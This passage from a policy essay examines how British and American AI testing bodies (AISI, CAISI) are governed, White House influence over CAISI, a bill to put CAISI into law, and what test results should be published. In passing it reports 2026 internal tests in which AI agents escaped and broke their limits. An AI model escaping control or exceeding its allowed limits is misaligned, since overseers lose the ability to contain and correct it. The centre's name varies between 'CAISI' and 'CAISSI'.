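The committee wants the safeguards to apply while companies are developing models, whereas the EU AI Act generally does not apply until a model reaches the market. The committee's approach would cover the internal tests in which agents escaped during 2026. But the committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's legal reach. A British regulator could not realistically halt a training run in either country.

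### The government's response and the AISI letter

By convention, ministers reply to a select committee within two months, so a reply is due by mid-January 2027. On 30 November, Burnham partly indicated the government's thinking. 10 Downing Street described him as asking developers to be transparent and offering AISI's help with independent evaluations, both of which leave cooperation voluntary. He also wants other countries to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should be able to check how they manage risks. That will make it awkward for the government to refuse similar rules at home.

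In the letter that Burnham quoted that day, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned him that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times. They added that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Few governments that hope to gain from AI would enjoy hearing this, so the letter is good evidence that AISI's leaders can be frank with the prime minister in private.

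The letter became public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. It is dated 29 November, and his office put it online the next day. He was then calling for an international agreement on AI, and the warning helped his case. Another prime minister, or Burnham at another time, could have kept it private, since no statute obliges AISI to publish. The letter's release is therefore little evidence of whether AISI could publish a finding that embarrassed the government.

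### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI's legal position is much like AISI's. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to give it details of their models. Congress funds the centre but has not yet established it or set its duties in law.

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, whom the government fired within days. At about that time the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, to help manage the centre, according to The Information (via Reuters and CNA). Cairncross's office later asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

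The next director resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the parent institute has also been the centre's acting director. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its decisions on AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change. An informal line of command is more worrying because it may leave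 no written order for Congress or a court to examine.

None of this proves that CAISSI has become bad at testing. Its chemistry benchmark with Scale AI came out in October, but Scale published it, so the public heard about the government's work from its commercial partner. No one has shown that the White House changed or suppressed a particular finding, but critics told the Associated Press that they feared the centre's findings could be altered or muted to please the technology industry. While the centre's reports stay private, outsiders cannot confirm or dismiss that fear.

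A reasonable argument for the move is that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. A tester whose results reach the White House the same day can influence a decision about a release, whereas a report that passes through the Commerce Department may arrive too late. AISI, which is moving into the prime minister's office, got more money that autumn and kept publishing, so working near the head of government doesn't by itself silence a testing body. The difference in 2026 was what the two governments wanted from their testers. Neither country had a law that would limit the damage if its leader wanted something else.

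The argument about money is weaker in the United States, because Congress decides CAISI's budget. Members who cannot read the centre's reports have less reason to increase its budget, and some may see the centre as an arm of the White House.

### The bill to put the centre into law

A bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give CAISSI a legal foundation and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

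Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's duties. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. By the estimates given earlier, $20 million would cover a little over half the cost of a body that repeats companies' tests, while $100 million would cover the cost of one that designs its own experiments. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because extra money is of limited use if the centre can't hire people to spend it well.

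The bill's chances depend on timing and on what else Congress attaches to it. If both chambers have not passed it by early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again in the new Congress. Obernolte has also drafted a broader framework with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which would give the centre a legal basis, set rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. That could draw the centre, which both parties support, into a fight about states' rights to regulate.

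Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican House members. Wiblin therefore expects a strong standalone AI law to be hard to pass, but thinks Congress could pass measures both parties already like or add provisions to must-pass bills. A modest bill for a testing centre fits that approach. Trump might even sign it, since it would double the budget of a unit that his staff now supervise.

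The president's attitude is a reason to read the text carefully. A law that gives the centre a name and a budget makes it harder to abolish, but by itself does not stop the government from firing the director or ending publication. The NRC's commissioners can also fire its research director at any time, but they serve fixed terms. CAISSI has no such commission above it.

### What secrecy protects and what a testing body can still publish

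A testing body has good reasons to keep some things private, such as test questions still in use, working jailbreaks, unfixed software flaws and the weapons information in its tests. Companies' records may reveal how they train their models, and evidence in an enforcement case may need protection until the case ends.

Most of this concerns the contents of a test, and the public mainly needs the result.

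| Subject | What the body can publish | What it should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Success rate, token limit, number of attempts, margin of error | The tasks, and any flaw that nobody has fixed |
| Safeguards | Whether testers broke them, how long it took, whether the company has repaired them | The method |
| Weapons | How much the model helped novices compared with the internet alone | Instructions, questions, classified material |
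| Loss of control | How often the model broke its limits, and what it did | Company code, and the identity of people affected |
| Company's own tests | Whether the body agrees with the company's verdict, and why | Details of training methods |

AISI has published results on hacking, safeguards, biology and an escaped agent in roughly this form, so the need to protect dangerous details can't explain why a body would stop publishing altogether.

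A published score is often not enough to judge an AI agent. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. If testers check only that it booked the right flight, they can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. A summary should describe what the agent did during a test as well as whether it succeeded, and testers can usually do this without revealing the task.

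Some officials will argue that even a test score helps an enemy by showing which model to steal or which defence is weakest. That risk can justify delaying publication, particularly for a model that only its developer has. Once a company has released the model, attackers can test it themselves, and the people who run hospitals and power grids need to know what it can do. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was pushing to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Few tests on those subjects would involve anything secret, so a blanket secrecy rule would withhold the results that are safest to publish.

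The case for secrecy is weaker still for the rules of a testing programme. In August 2026 the US government produced a framework for testing frontier models before release but has not published it. CAISI has a part in it, according to CNA. Keeping the test questions secret stops companies from preparing for them, but keeping the thresholds secret has no comparable benefit. If the thresholds are secret, a company cannot tell whether the government treated it like its rivals, and officials can decide what counts as a pass after they have seen the score. A published framework could state the hazards, the thresholds, the time allowed and who makes the decision without revealing any test tasks.

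### Safeguards to write into law

The head of the research body should have a fixed term of about five years, so that it does not match the electoral cycle. The government should be able to dismiss the head only for misconduct, incapacity or neglect of duty, and should have to give the legislature its reasons in writing. Under these rules, the government could not have removed CAISSI's director within days without explaining why. The law should also limit how long an acting head may serve, perhaps to six months, after which the body's most senior researcher would take over until the government appoints a new head.

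American law may not allow the strongest protections against dismissal. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Congress might have a stronger case for protecting the head of a research body with no enforcement powers, but the outcome is uncertain. It could at least require 30 days' notice and written reasons, as it does for the inspectors general who audit federal departments. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving that notice, so the rule does more to make a dismissal politically damaging than to prevent it.

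Protecting the head is not enough if other officials can instruct the staff directly. Ministers and presidents have to make the decisions, so they should be free to request research on a subject, but they should do so in writing. The body should publish a list of these requests every year, with short delays for sensitive ones. Under this rule, an informal request to report to the White House would be improper unless somebody put it on record. The law should also forbid anyone outside the body from changing a finding.

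The law should require the body to publish by default. Within 30 days of a model's release, it should publish a summary naming the version tested, the threshold and the verdict, even if the result is unwelcome. Exceptions should be limited to unfixed flaws, dangerous instructions, classified information, trade secrets, test questions still in use and evidence in open cases. Each time the body uses an exception, it should give a written reason and an expiry date. A legislative committee or a judge with security clearance should be able to read the full version. The body should also publish how many reports it has withheld. If it then stopped publishing, anyone could see that it was breaking the law, without Congress having to ask.

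Companies may object that they will share less with the body if it has to publish. The rule will probably deter some of them, mostly where the law gives the body no right of access. Those that cooperate will at least know in advance what will become public, which they can't know when a minister decides case by case.

Staff, advisers and outside reviewers should declare their shares, job offers and research funding, as the EU's Scientific Panel members already do. They should also declare old contracts. Former employees told the Commons committee that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage people in the industry from raising concerns. A researcher who joins a public body from an AI company may still be bound by such a contract or be waiting for shares to vest, and the head of the body needs to know this before assigning that person to test the company's models.

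The same rules should cover the officials above the researchers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI czar before he moved to the president's technology advisory council. Officials in such posts can influence which dangers a government studies without joining a testing team.

The law should also set a waiting period before staff move to regulated firms. Six months is reasonable for a tester who wants to join a company whose model they have examined in the past year, and a year for the head. Recruits from a company should not work on its models for a similar period. The public body should pay people while they wait, or the rule will mostly hurt those without savings. If 15 of 100 technical staff left each year and all of them needed six months' pay, this would cost $1.5 million at the $200,000 a year assumed in the earlier budgets. That is less than 2% of what the largest of the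 three bodies spends.

Outsiders should review the research plan every year, before the head approves it. Reviews can become a formality, as the annual reports to Congress on NRC research did, so the law should require the head to publish an answer to every recommendation within 90 days. Reviewers should come from universities, foreign institutes and other safety regulators, with a minority from firms that test AI models. They should see the projects that the body rejected or stopped as well as the ones it plans to run, so that if a study of a powerful company's newest model is dropped, they can ask who dropped it.
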